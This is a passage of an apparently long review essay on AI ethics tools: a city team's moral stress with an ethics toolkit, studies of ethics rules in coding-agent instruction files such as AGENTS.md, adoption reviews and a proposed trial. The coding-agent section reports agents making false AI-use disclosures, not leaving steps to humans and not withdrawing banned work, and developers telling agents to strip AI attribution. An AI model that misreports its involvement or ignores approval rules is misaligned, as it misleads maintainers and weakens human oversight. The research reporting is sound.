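### Within the team: Nadine's list of tasks

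The team planned its work in three-week sprints. At the start of each sprint, it chose tasks from a backlog, a running list of things to do. Nadine saw that any workshop idea missing from the backlog would never get done, so she rewrote the ideas as ordinary tasks. One was to describe a second imaginary user of the route planner, someone with more complicated needs. Nadine added to the task that whoever did it should work with a designer, because the choice would shape the whole project and she worried that somebody would forget.

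Her colleagues appreciated this, and it is a good example of workflow fit. Adapting Microsoft's checklist takes similar planning and coordination. But each time Nadine worded a task, she decided how much of the original concern to keep and who would deal with it. The rest of the team could then work on a well-defined job, while she did much of the worrying. She disliked her title because she took responsibility seriously, and said "it is just too much on my shoulder".

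The toolkit also only partly fit the team's work. It assumes that a project has a beginning, but other departments usually came to the team with a problem and a possible solution already in mind. By the time the team held its workshop, somebody had already made several of the important decisions. Sprints also require a team to define when a task is finished, and Rattay points out that ethical dilemmas have no such end point. The team had to settle for "good enough" and felt guilty about it. Its members found changes to other work processes annoying, but they saw a late ethics workshop as a failure to act responsibly.

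### With other departments: a chatbot for the city

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, other departments became eager to use AI, and upper management asked the team to develop an internal version for the city. The team asked "who are we doing this for and why are we building this?" at an ethics workshop, and the question came up again while it was refining the backlog and planning the next sprint. In a workshop on a similar project, Paul wondered whether a language model was just "a convenient hammer that makes every problem look like a nail".

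The city's legal staff could say whether a project complied with the rules, but the team often had doubts about projects that could meet every regulation and still seem like a bad idea. One member expected the decision to be "a sort of political choice" that a manager would eventually have to approve. This phrase is ambiguous in a city government, because managers can make some value judgements themselves while others belong to the politicians above them. It was not always clear which kind the team was dealing with.

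According to Rattay, the toolkit had no procedure for passing a dilemma up to management. The workshop had given the team a good question, but the participants couldn't answer it and no one else was required to.

### With the public: pavements and parked bicycles

To help people who use wheelchairs, the team developed a computer vision model that measured the usable width of the city's pavements, accounting for trees, signs, roadworks and rubbish. The team realised only afterwards that the same model could detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. The city could use it to fine people even where a flowerpot was in nobody's way, or where there was nowhere else to leave a bicycle. "We were so well meaning," Paul said, and then wondered whether they should have done it at all.

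The team tried to make sure others recognised the potential for misuse. But it also wanted to be open about its models and perhaps share them, which could make misuse harder to prevent. Workshops could not resolve this conflict between openness and protection.

In a workshop, the team agreed that the manifesto's ideals required changes to the streets themselves, which an app like the route planner could not provide, and it added a note to share data on obstacles with city officials. The next day, Nadine reflected that a good app might take pressure off the departments responsible for making the streets accessible. "Are we not really consolidating the situation instead of changing it?" she asked. Eli had started moving bicycles out of the way of wheelchair users when she could.

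The team also struggled with a much simpler task, publishing its code in the city's public register. It had repeatedly resolved to do this, everyone knew how, and nobody had forbidden it, yet the task stayed on the to-do list. Nadine told Rattay that publishing code made people feel "kind of naked", so they became nervous and perfectionist. This discomfort seems to have delayed publication, which the manifesto asked for.

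### How far one team's experience goes

The group was small, welcomed a researcher and already cared about inclusion. It worked for a public body, where civil servants have a duty to raise concerns, and it mostly built prototypes. A company team with a sales target might drop the workshops sooner, but it might also have a product manager who could answer the team's questions immediately.

The study can't establish how much of the stress came from the toolkit. Rattay arrived after the training, so she could not compare the team's mood before and after it, and the researchers did not measure stress with a questionnaire. The sudden demand for AI would have put pressure on the team anyway. The researchers read the team's requests for feedback as a sign of moral stress. In Rattay's first week, Paul told her, "You can tell us what we are doing wrong!" That may have been anxiety, but people also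 say such things to be polite to a visiting expert.

In the second team, which serves as an informal comparison, few members felt invested in ethics work. Members told Rattay that "we are always working human-centred, so we are already ethical", and that they didn't need to consider ethics because they did not work with sensitive data. The team had frequent conflicts, and Rattay suggests that people who can't rely on their colleagues' support will avoid discussions that might expose their doubts. That is plausible, but the members may also have been less interested partly because they had seen less of the toolkit. *Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2024) mentions that only part of the team had attended the training when the study began.

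Some evidence of similar strain comes from *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026). Practitioners interviewed for it described "ethical fatigue", and one said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". They were complaining about employers who undervalued ethical goals, which suggests that practitioners can feel this way without a toolkit but doesn't show that an ethics tool would cause such fatigue.

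### Is the discomfort a fault?

Rattay and colleagues regard moral stress as an inevitable part of this work and a sign of growth. There is a good case for this, because the pavement model could help the city fine people, and a team that felt entirely comfortable with it would have understood its own product less well. The workshops were also meant to bring out doubts that people had no other occasion to mention, and these doubts led to some changes in the team's plans, such as the second imaginary user and the note about obstacles.

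However, this reading makes it hard to tell whether the toolkit failed. Rattay argues that if ethics work isn't hard, a team is probably not engaging with it fully. But if discomfort shows that a tool is working and comfort shows that people aren't really using it, no feeling could count against the tool. Only its effect on practice can show whether it works, and the researchers chose to focus on the team's emotions rather than on how its projects turned out. The ethicist who ran the training had hoped that teams would enjoy the method and feel that it improved their work, so the toolkit fell short of at least one of its makers' aims.

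On the other reading, the stress came from fixable faults. The toolkit had no route to management, the workshops came too late, and one person carried too much of the responsibility. Apparently nobody had warned the team that doubt was normal, so its members took their unease as a sign that they were using the toolkit badly. These faults could do lasting harm. Rattay and colleagues cite research on nurses and managers in which unaddressed moral stress led to worse care and decisions, and made some people avoid moral questions or leave their jobs.

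Each reading fits some of the episodes. Brown and Solbakk distinguish constraints that an institution could remove from those that come with being human, such as limited knowledge and obligations that conflict. The unanswered question about the chatbot belongs mainly to the first kind. Management could have named someone who had to reply before the next sprint. The pavement model is closer to the second, because even a well-run city would have to weigh help for wheelchair users against the risk of more surveillance. Better design can remove the first kind of stress without making the team any less thoughtful, but a toolkit that removed the second would probably do so by hiding the problem. (Whether designers should deliberately build in such friction is a separate question.)

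The remedies differ too. Rattay and colleagues recommend that organisations support teams emotionally, for example with debriefing sessions where people can admit feeling inadequate. This might have helped with the pavement model, and perhaps with publishing the code. It would have done little about the chatbot, because the team would have felt better but still had no answer to its question. The researchers also want the whole organisation to commit to ethics work, but they say much less about who should have the power to stop a project. Unlike the union at Örebro, which could hold up a planning system, Nadine could only add a task to a list.

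The city could test how much of the stress is avoidable by giving some teams a named manager who must answer their questions and comparing them with teams that have only the current toolkit. If the teams with a manager felt less stress and changed their projects at least as often, the lack of a route to management was a fault, and the stress it caused served no purpose. If they felt less stress but also raised fewer problems, that would be a reason for concern.

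Until then, the people who care most are likely to do most of the emotional labour. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025), which cites the city study, notes that this labour is unevenly distributed and argues that designers of ethics tools should plan for it. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when they had to represent inclusive perspectives in otherwise uniform teams. A team could rotate the role of ethics owner, but a reluctant colleague might write the tasks more narrowly than Nadine did.

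## Ethics rules that developers write for coding agents

In the European city, Nadine rewrote her team's ethical concerns as ordinary tasks because she knew nobody would act on them otherwise. Many developers now do something similar for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a project's files, change the code and run it with little supervision. Developers give these agents written instructions, some of which concern honesty, privacy or human approval. They didn't need a specially designed ethics tool, and they put the rules in files they already maintain, so the rules fit their workflow about as closely as any guidance could.

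### How one sentence steers an agent

Developers keep an agent's configuration files alongside the project's code. The best known is a plain text file named AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The agent loads this file at the start of every session, so developers don't have to repeat their instructions. The AGENTS.md website suggests sections on topics such as testing, code style and security, but not ethics. Other configuration files hold instructions for one kind of task ("skills") or for a helper agent with a particular job ("subagents").

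In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions for coding agents, in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. The median set of instructions was 818 words long.

A single line in an instruction file can change what a coding agent does throughout a project. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a line to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. The line required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. An agent is very unlikely to write that comment unprompted, so its presence shows that the agent followed the instruction.

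With Claude Code and the model claude-opus-5, the comment appeared everywhere it should in 78.0 per cent of sessions when the instruction was direct, and in 64.2 per cent when the researchers reworded it as a condition beginning with "If". With the less capable claude-sonnet-5, it did so in 71.6 per cent of sessions with the direct instruction and 17.3 per cent with a version beginning with "Never". Two other models, which the researchers ran in a different agent, seldom complied with any version. Many ethics rules are conditions or prohibitions, so wording could also affect how often agents follow them, although the researchers tried only one sentence of each kind.

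### Ethics statements in 40,079 files

The main study of ethics in these files is *Ethics by Configuration*, for which Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 GitHub repositories. They used eight AI principles published by the Australian government in 2019 as their measure of ethics. Two language models checked whether each section of each file matched a principle, and a file counted as ethics-related if either model found a match.

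The researchers also labelled 1,055 files by hand. They used some of these to improve the models' instructions and kept 962 to test the result. After weighting to represent the whole collection, about 85 per cent of the files that the models flagged were relevant by the human standard, and the models found about 89 per cent of the relevant files. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The models flagged 39.4 per cent of files, so the corrected share is

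39.4% × 0.85 / 0.89 = 37.6%.

Labels for individual principles vary more in accuracy. In a separate check, 98 per cent of the accountability labels were correct, compared with 71 per cent of the labels for human-centred values.

At least one ethics-related statement appeared in 61.5 per cent of the repositories. The table gives the share of files that matched each principle, with an example rule.

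| Principle | Files | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | "Report facts, then your reading" |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of logs and error messages |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Never "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass" |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Have every new label "translated into all 11 locales" |
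| Contestability | 1.2% | Begin each code review by stating that it is "not the final word" |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Never ask a reviewer to change their rating of a product |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Send a project no more than 10 proposed changes a day |

Ethics-related statements were more common in instructions for particular tasks than in general ones. They appeared in 64.2 per cent of subagent files and 55.8 per cent of skills, compared with 37.1 per cent of general files such as AGENTS.md. Developers seem to think of these rules when they hand over a specific job, such as reviewing code.

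### Ethics or ordinary engineering

Gao and colleagues counted statements whose content matched a principle, whatever the developer's reason for writing them, and they acknowledge that some may simply be good engineering. These figures therefore don't necessarily mean that most of these projects have adopted AI ethics, which would be striking given how few public projects use fairness libraries. For example, one project blocks a command that discards changes because "Destructive resets have caused work loss multiple times". That rule counts towards reliability and safety, but a developer who had never heard of AI ethics could have written it.

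The count also depends heavily on how the researchers treated borderline cases. In a first run, the models had only the definitions of the eight principles, and at least one model flagged 5,443 of 41,050 files, or 13 per cent. The researchers then added examples of how they had settled borderline cases, and the share eventually rose to 39.4 per cent. This brought the models much closer to the human labels, but most of the files in the final count are probably ones that neither model flagged in the first run.

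The files seldom show why an instruction was included, since Zarzycki found that 74.0 per cent of instructions came without a reason. Developers did not necessarily write the text, either. A third of the instruction sets in his census showed traces of an automatic generator, another software tool, text shared with other projects, or creation with an AI agent's help. Four in five had changed since they were created, so most projects had at least returned to them.

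A rule that keeps passwords out of logs protects people whatever the developer's motive for writing it. But developers' motives help predict which rules they will write and which they will never think of.

### Whose problems the rules address

Anthropic advises developers to add an instruction when its agent "makes the same mistake a second time". This is sensible, but it produces rules about mistakes that developers can see. A developer soon notices a deleted file, but may not notice if an agent changes a bank's loan model so that it refuses more creditworthy women, because the program still runs and the developer never meets the women.

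Gao and colleagues read 702 samples from 679 files and noted whom each one mentioned. Of the samples, 57 per cent mentioned developers, maintainers (the people who run a project and approve changes) or other members of the project's community, and only 20 per cent mentioned end users or society. Rules can also benefit people they don't mention, so these figures probably understate how much the rules protect people outside the project.

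The rules' focus on the project rather than its users is clearest for accountability. Of the 95 files that the researchers read for this principle, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, and 15 required a person to review the result. Approval can save a developer from an unwanted deletion, but it doesn't make anyone answerable to the people who use the software. Rules about wellbeing also often concerned the wellbeing of the project. For example, a limit of 10 proposed changes a day exists so that human reviewers can keep up.

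Fairness is the main exception, since 63 per cent of the 93 files examined for it mentioned end users. Their rules covered translation, accessibility for disabled people, and plain wording for people with less expertise. These rules benefit users and were often specific enough to check. But none of the 93 files dealt with discrimination or bias, which the Australian definition of fairness explicitly includes.

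Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) searched for ethical guidance that developers had written for coding agents, inspected 25 repositories and published six examples in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*. One was an instruction to test a system for bias using people with the same qualifications but different names, such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel. It came from a collection of sample instructions for other projects to copy, so it isn't evidence that anyone ran the test on a product. Another was an instruction to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", and the researchers doubted that an agent could derive any particular behaviour from it.

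Even with no examples in 93 files, the true share could be as high as about 4 per cent, or roughly 90 of the fairness-related files in the whole collection. Most software, such as a library for drawing charts, makes no decisions about people and so has little need for a rule on discrimination. Gao and colleagues did not report how many projects that score or sort people have such a rule, which would be more informative.

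For a bank, the rule could be very short: "After any change to the loan model, compare approval rates for creditworthy men and women, and stop if they differ by more than two percentage points." A developer could add it in a minute, and the agent would load it in every session. But fitting easily into the workflow doesn't give anyone a reason to write the rule. Developers who write their own guidance mostly do so for problems they have themselves, and loan applicants can't add a rule to the bank's AGENTS.md.

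### Rules against crediting AI

Some developers use these files to make their work less transparent. Of the 95 files examined for transparency, 15 dealt with whether to credit AI, and in six of those, developers told the agent to leave out or remove the credit. One included the words "Nothing carries AI attribution".

Zarzycki's larger census found the same split. Among files with rules on commit messages, the short notes that describe each saved change, 7.4 per cent prohibited crediting AI and 3.5 per cent required it. For pull requests, in which someone proposes a change for others to review, more files required disclosure (5.7 per cent) than prohibited it (1.9 per cent). These figures are approximate because they come from a language model's uncorrected labels.

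Maintainers who write rules for outside contributors are much keener on disclosure. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular open-source projects, and found that 48.8 per cent required people to disclose their use of AI. Maintainers want to know because they have to review a growing number of poor AI-generated contributions, often as volunteers. Contributors may have reason not to tell them if disclosure makes rejection more likely.

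A project may forbid crediting AI without intending to hide its use. Hora and colleagues note that some projects forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that certain agents add automatically, while others require an "Assisted-by" line. Maintainers could ban the "Co-authored-by" line because they don't regard software as an author and still expect disclosure elsewhere. Gao and colleagues did not check whether the six files contradicted their projects' own policies.

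### Whether agents follow the rules

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents followed any of these instructions. The broadest evidence on ordinary instructions comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), which checked 2,053 of them against changes that agents had made in real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the changes it applied to, but they followed most instructions either every time (54.4 per cent of instructions) or never (37.3 per cent).

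These figures are rough because half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and about three in ten of the automatic checks that the researchers sampled did not measure the instruction correctly. The method also can't test rules that leave no trace in the code. If an agent deletes a file, the saved change doesn't show whether it asked first, so the method misses the most common kind of accountability rule.

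*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) came closer to testing ethics rules. The researchers gave four agents 106 real programming problems from 49 repositories with rules on AI contributions. The rules required contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, leave a step to a human, or not use AI at all. In some runs, the researchers copied the relevant rule into AGENTS.md. In others, they let the agent finish, told it which rule it had broken, and gave it one chance to fix the violation. The table shows the range across the four agents.

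| Rule | Followed without help | Followed when quoted in AGENTS.md | Put right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Feedback usually got an agent to add a missing step but seldom to withdraw finished work. Some disclosures were false. Two of the agents sometimes credited another company's model, and in some runs an agent ticked a box stating that no one had used AI.

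The zeros for leaving a step to a human are limited evidence against accountability rules because they come from only nine or ten runs per agent. The task also conflicted with the rule, since the researchers had asked the agent to solve the problem. According to the AGENTS.md website, a user's explicit request overrides the file, so an agent that carried on may have been following the format's priorities. A developer's rule about asking before deleting files creates less conflict. Companies have released stronger models since this test, but the strongest model tested was the least likely to withdraw banned work.

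Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, it recommends a hook, a script that runs automatically before the agent acts. A hook could stop an agent from saving a password with the code, or run the bank's comparison of men and women. Yet hooks, settings and files that connect agents to other software made up only 1.4 per cent of the ethics-related files that Gao and colleagues found. The true share may be somewhat higher because their method could miss rules written as code.

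Accessibility is the only part of fairness that has been tested directly. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites without special instructions. None was fully accessible, and no agent ran an accessibility check. The researchers then repeated 24 builds with a general accessibility skill and again with one for colour contrast. The general skill raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100. The contrast skill cut the share of page elements with poor contrast from 12.5 to 4.0 per cent. Written instructions can therefore change what an agent builds, although none of these websites was fully accessible either.

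The skills would probably help less in ordinary use. The researchers had edited them so that agents would apply them automatically, whereas almost all the popular accessibility skills they examined ran only when a developer asked for them. The general skill also lowered the websites' average score on tests of whether their features worked by 19 points, well above the typical variation of about 7 points between repeated builds. A developer would notice a broken shopping list sooner than a blind customer's difficulties, and might delete the accessibility skill to fix the list.

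## What reviews of the whole field show about evaluation and use

The European city's toolkit had more support than most AI ethics tools get, and Microsoft's fairness checklist had more attention from researchers, so these cases may not be typical. Two reviews cover more of the field, one by Berman and colleagues on how researchers evaluate the tools and one by Deng and colleagues on what practitioners say about using them. Practitioners seem to use ethics tools more than they did a few years ago, but neither review can establish that better design is the reason.

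### What the evaluations measured

Berman and colleagues found 37 publications about the 27 tools they studied. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability. Nine publications used workshops and three used think-aloud interviews. Thirteen relied at least partly on a worked example, an illustrative case study or the makers' own experience with the tool. Such evidence can show what a tool is for, but not whether people other than its makers could use it.

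Many evaluators described their tasks or participants as "real world", but their studies usually reproduced only some real-world conditions. They often used standard public datasets, such as records from the 1994 US census. Some recruited only at the large technology company where they worked, and others mainly recruited computer science students. In one study, each participant played the decision-maker for a team, but the team was represented only by a document containing a colleague's supposed analysis, so nobody could argue with the participant and no manager could overrule the decision.

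When participants misused a tool, evaluators tended to blame its design rather than the training or support that came with it, which makes redesign look like the obvious fix.

Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning a tool's effect on practice. One tested a workshop guide in a classroom, and another tested a workshop guide in a series of pilot workshops. A third claimed its workshop had a "societal impact" because it helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth merely acknowledged that user-focused measures "only partially capture what is instrumental to project success". None of the four provides good evidence that a company changed a product.

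Berman and colleagues also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which is whether a tool can produce the desired result under ideal conditions. The experiment that gave engineers a datasheet and 25 minutes to plan a camera system tested efficacy. A datasheet could pass such a test and still have no effect at a company where nobody opens it.

### Why usability studies cannot explain adoption

Testing whether easier tools attract more users requires a usability measure and a usage figure for each of many tools, and few studies collect both. Among the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues studied, 13 had more than 20 academic citations and eight had more than 40 copies on GitHub, but citations and copies are poor substitutes for usage figures. The evaluations also measured usability in such different ways that their results can't be used to rank the tools by ease of use.

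Even with better measurements, reviews would still miss some tools. Makers may never publish a tool that testers found unusable, and reviewers tend to leave out tools that nobody uses. Berman and colleagues dropped five tools that were obsolete or no longer online. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, narrowed 57 candidate toolkits to 27 and excluded seven that seemed to have low use. This was reasonable because they wanted to study toolkits that practitioners might encounter, but a study of why tools fail would have to include the failed ones.

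Leaving out unpublished tools can even reverse the apparent effect of usability. Suppose that developers make 50 tools that are easy to use and 50 that are hard. Teams adopt 20 of the easy tools and five of the hard ones, so an easy tool is four times as likely to be used. Now suppose that developers publish every easy tool but abandon a hard one unless a team is already using it. A reviewer would find 50 easy tools, 40 per cent in use, and five hard tools, all in use, so hard tools would seem more likely to be used.

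Berman and colleagues found no evidence of use for seven of their 27 tools, but they did not compare the usability of these seven with that of the other 20, so this finding doesn't settle the question either. They had tried to include widely adopted tools, so the share without evidence of use is probably higher among the tools they did not choose.

### More use, but still a low priority

In studies since 2023, Deng and colleagues found a rise in adoption that extends to company policies and routines. Some companies now apply responsible-AI criteria when they buy software as well as when they build it. Some teams look for bias in their training data while still deciding what problem to solve, whereas earlier studies often found that teams reacted only after someone outside the company complained.

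Yet people still commonly complain that ethics work gets low priority, and more than 100 of the 161 studies report that many of the tools, policies and guidelines are too abstract for practitioners' projects. In a 2024 survey, more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe were still struggling to apply guidelines from major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. These findings are compatible with rising adoption, since a company can require a fairness test before every launch but give the team only one afternoon to do it.

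Deng and colleagues infer the rise in use by comparing what participants said in earlier and later studies. They do not estimate what share of practitioners used a tool in any year, and some of the later studies are weak evidence of a rise. For example, they cite the 2024 study of Microsoft's fairness checklist as a sign that practitioners now adapt such checklists and build them into their work, but only four of its 13 participants had used an AI ethics checklist. They also cite the interviews about Google's People + AI Guidebook, for which the researchers recruited only people who had already used the guidebook.

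Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, so they are a poor guide to teams that build products on large language models.

Several reviewers work for companies whose tools they reviewed. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review are at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the review's criteria. Two of the three who wrote the 2024 review were at Google Research, and their sample included model cards and the What-If Tool, both from Google. Such ties might make reviewers too optimistic about adoption, but are less likely to have produced the unflattering findings about low priority and missing evidence.

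### Possible causes of the rise

Part of the rise may come from changes in who researchers interviewed. Suppose one practitioner in ten used a fairness toolkit in both 2021 and 2025. Researchers who interviewed 20 ordinary data scientists in 2021 would find about two users. If researchers in 2025 interviewed 20 responsible-AI specialists and 16 of them used a toolkit, adoption would seem to have risen from 10 to 80 per cent, although it had not changed.

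One study avoids this problem. According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. A change of interviewees can't explain this, although three more years of experience might have made them more aware of such issues. But the finding is about how important they thought ethics had become, not whether they used any tools.

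Better tools could also have attracted more users. Practitioners praised the toolkits for sparing them from writing everything from scratch. Of the 161 studies, 19 proposed something new for a particular application, field or stage of development, and practitioners helped design many of these. For example, researchers worked with 10 practitioners on Farsight, which helps people think of possible harms while they prototype a product that uses a language model. But complaints that tools are too abstract continued into 2024 and 2025, which is some evidence that better design wasn't the main cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a tool with more users will also attract more complaints.

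New specialist jobs are a more convincing explanation. When a company hires someone to test for fairness, a fairness tool becomes useful by Davis's definition because it helps that person do their job. The tool could therefore gain regular users without anyone improving it.

Ethics tools may lose these users if the company cuts their jobs. Deng and colleagues describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed and note that designers, user researchers and policy staff in these roles often lack job security. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) mentions that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual workers into product teams. Such a move could bring ethics closer to daily work, or it could leave one person to raise ethical concerns against the resistance of a whole team working to a deadline.

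Regulation probably helped to create some of these jobs. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and they often attributed this to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. But that law has applied since 2018, and many practitioners in studies from 2019 to 2022 still hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work. The prospect of AI-specific laws fits the timing of these jobs better. Deng and colleagues found that companies often wrote policies and hired staff before any rule applied to them.

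Even in finance, hiring and healthcare, where laws against discrimination already applied, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Customer demand seems to matter too. Participants in two recent studies said that their companies gave more support to work on explaining a model's outputs once customers had visibly asked for it. But the customer is often another business. A bank that buys a loan model may want explanations that satisfy its auditors, and the applicants the model rejects have no contract with the seller that they could threaten to cancel.

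These causes are hard to separate because one can lead to another. For example, a new law may prompt a company to hire a specialist, who adopts a toolkit and then agrees to an interview about it. Some of the rise is probably real. Specialist jobs and regulation seem to explain it better than improved design does, although only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

### What engineers could do about a problem

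Many ethics tools are meant to make someone notice a problem, but that person may have no power to fix it. Wong and colleagues read their 27 toolkits to see what kind of work users were expected to do. Most presented ethics as technical work for individual data scientists or engineers. Many recommended consulting people outside the company but gave little guidance on whom to choose or how to involve them.

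The toolkits were also written as if their users had a good deal of influence. According to one set of cards, "all team members should be empowered to trust their instincts" and pause a project, but a card can't give an employee that power. Wong and colleagues found only one toolkit with resources for workplace organising, in which employees act together to win more say over what their company does. Technology companies helped make 16 of the 27 toolkits, which may partly explain this, since few employers would publish instructions for organising their own staff.

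In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to engineers who had already noticed a problem. They surveyed 115 people from May to August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The participants worked on many kinds of software, not just AI, and most interviewees did not work for large technology companies.

Engineers had the most success when an ethical problem was also a fault in the product. One engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. After several high-profile crane accidents, the company was keen to investigate, and it traced the problem to a mistake in data entry.

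Problems with intended features were harder to fix. Another engineer objected to rounding the GPS coordinates of properties, because people near the edge of a flood zone might wrongly lose access to insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties on the boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. At a company that made payday loans, an engineer thought it would be pointless to raise a concern about the business itself because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

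Some engineers changed projects by appealing to the company's interests. One was worried about a project that would identify people from photographs. He persuaded managers to switch to checking whether two photographs showed the same person, arguing that the team didn't have enough staff for identification, which was harder. Another engineer refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered the update.

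Participants mentioned dependants, debts and medical conditions as reasons to keep quiet. Some foreign workers in the United States who lose their job have to find another quickly or leave the country. Resigning didn't always stop the project. In one case the company hired someone else, while in another the client cancelled the work.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns and chose to respond, so the study can't show how often managers dismiss such concerns. Participants may not have thought problems that a manager fixed quickly were worth reporting. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) gives some evidence that concerns of this kind are common. In a survey it describes, more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though this doesn't show whether they had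 tried to change anything.

The engineers in these interviews noticed the problem without a checklist, but many needed time, money or a decision from somebody more senior. A checklist could still help people who would otherwise notice nothing. But a tool that only helps people find problems will leave many in the same position as the engineer with the flood-insurance data. Olson (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, considers it unsustainable to depend on individuals' initiative without institutional support.

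### A study that could separate the causes

A large randomised trial could compare the effects of design with those of circumstances. Researchers could recruit ten teams from each of 30 companies that build models for lending, insurance or hiring. In every company, eight teams would receive a version of the same fairness review and two would receive nothing new. The 240 teams with a review would differ in four randomly assigned ways.

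| What differs | Half of the teams | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | A plain document | The same questions in a layout that specialists have tested and improved |
| Participation | Questions that researchers wrote | Questions that practitioners from other companies chose |
| Workflow fit | A separate website | A step in the software where the team already reviews code |
| Support | Voluntary, with no extra time | A manager requires the review, sets aside time for it and must answer the team's questions |

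There are 16 combinations, so 15 teams would use each one. For any single feature, researchers could still compare all 120 teams that had it with the 120 that didn't. That would give them about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in adoption of 18 percentage points, such as 59 per cent against 41. They would need about four times as many teams to detect an effect of the same size when testing whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether ease of use matters only when the review is voluntary.

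The last row of the table combines a mandate, time and access to a decision-maker, so the trial could not show which of the three mattered most. It would show whether together they matter more than the tool's design, which is the more urgent question. If this support raised adoption by 40 points and each design improvement raised it by five, companies would do better to spend their money on support.

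Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down a "theory of change", the sequence of steps by which a tool is supposed to achieve its aim, and test each step where possible. For this review, researchers could record whether:

1. the team opens the review and completes it;
2. someone identifies a problem;
3. a person with authority responds;
4. the team changes, delays or abandons the model;
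5. creditworthy or qualified people in different groups get more equal treatment.

Computer logs and project records would cover most of the first four steps. For the fifth, independent auditors could test each model at the start and end of the trial without knowing which version the team had used. The 60 teams without a review would show how much the models improved anyway. Researchers could also survey all the teams about moral stress, which troubled the team in the European city.

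The trial should last at least 18 months, because interest in a new tool may fade within weeks and a team may need a year to release a model and revise it. After the first month, the researchers should stop contacting the teams about the review, because reminders give teams a reason to use it.

Such a trial would be expensive, and the companies that agreed to it would probably care more about fairness than most. Teams might copy a better version of the tool from colleagues, which would make the differences look smaller than they are. The tool would also have to stay much the same during the trial, and software changes quickly. A single company could run a cheaper trial by introducing a tool to its departments in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting.

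Whatever a study's design, researchers should register it before it starts and publish the results even if nobody uses the tool. Berman and colleagues suggest the What Works Clearinghouse as a model. The US Department of Education created it to collect evaluations of teaching methods and judge how reliable those evaluations are. A similar collection for ethics tools would be most useful if it included evaluations of tools that failed.

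## Why a disputed value differs from a user requirement

A trial of fairness reviews would have to measure whether a model treats different groups of people more equally, but measures of fairness can conflict, and informed people disagree about which matters most. Someone testing a software menu seldom has this problem. The disagreement affects the whole case for designing ethics tools like other software, because that case assumes we can tell when a tool has worked.

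The argument against relying on usability has four steps.

1. Usability tests usually measure how well people reach the goals they bring to a tool.
2. An ethics tool exists partly to make people question those goals.
3. Many of the people it should protect never use it.
4. People dispute what it would mean for the tool to succeed.

If these claims are right, a satisfied user is weak evidence that an ethics tool works. Suppose a data scientist wants to launch a loan model on Friday. She will be pleased with a fairness review that lets her do so with a clear conscience. She may be upset by a review that shows the model refuses creditworthy women, and nobody will ask those women to rate the review.

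User satisfaction could even be evidence that a tool doesn't improve decisions. Suppose that half of all ethics tools improve decisions and the other half change nothing, and that 60 per cent of users like the tools that help, while 80 per cent like those that don't. If a randomly chosen user likes a tool, the chance that it improves decisions falls from 50 to 43 per cent. Real users may well prefer tools that teach them something, but a satisfaction score can't show whether they do.

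The first step needs a qualification, because the ISO definition of usability refers to "specified" goals, and a researcher can specify a goal that the user didn't choose. For example, she could hide a known flaw in a loan model, ask 20 data scientists to audit it, and count how many find the flaw. This would be a usability test of something that matters to loan applicants, and it would largely answer the first three steps. It wouldn't answer the fourth, because the researcher would still have to decide what counts as a flaw.

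### Gallie's championship without a referee

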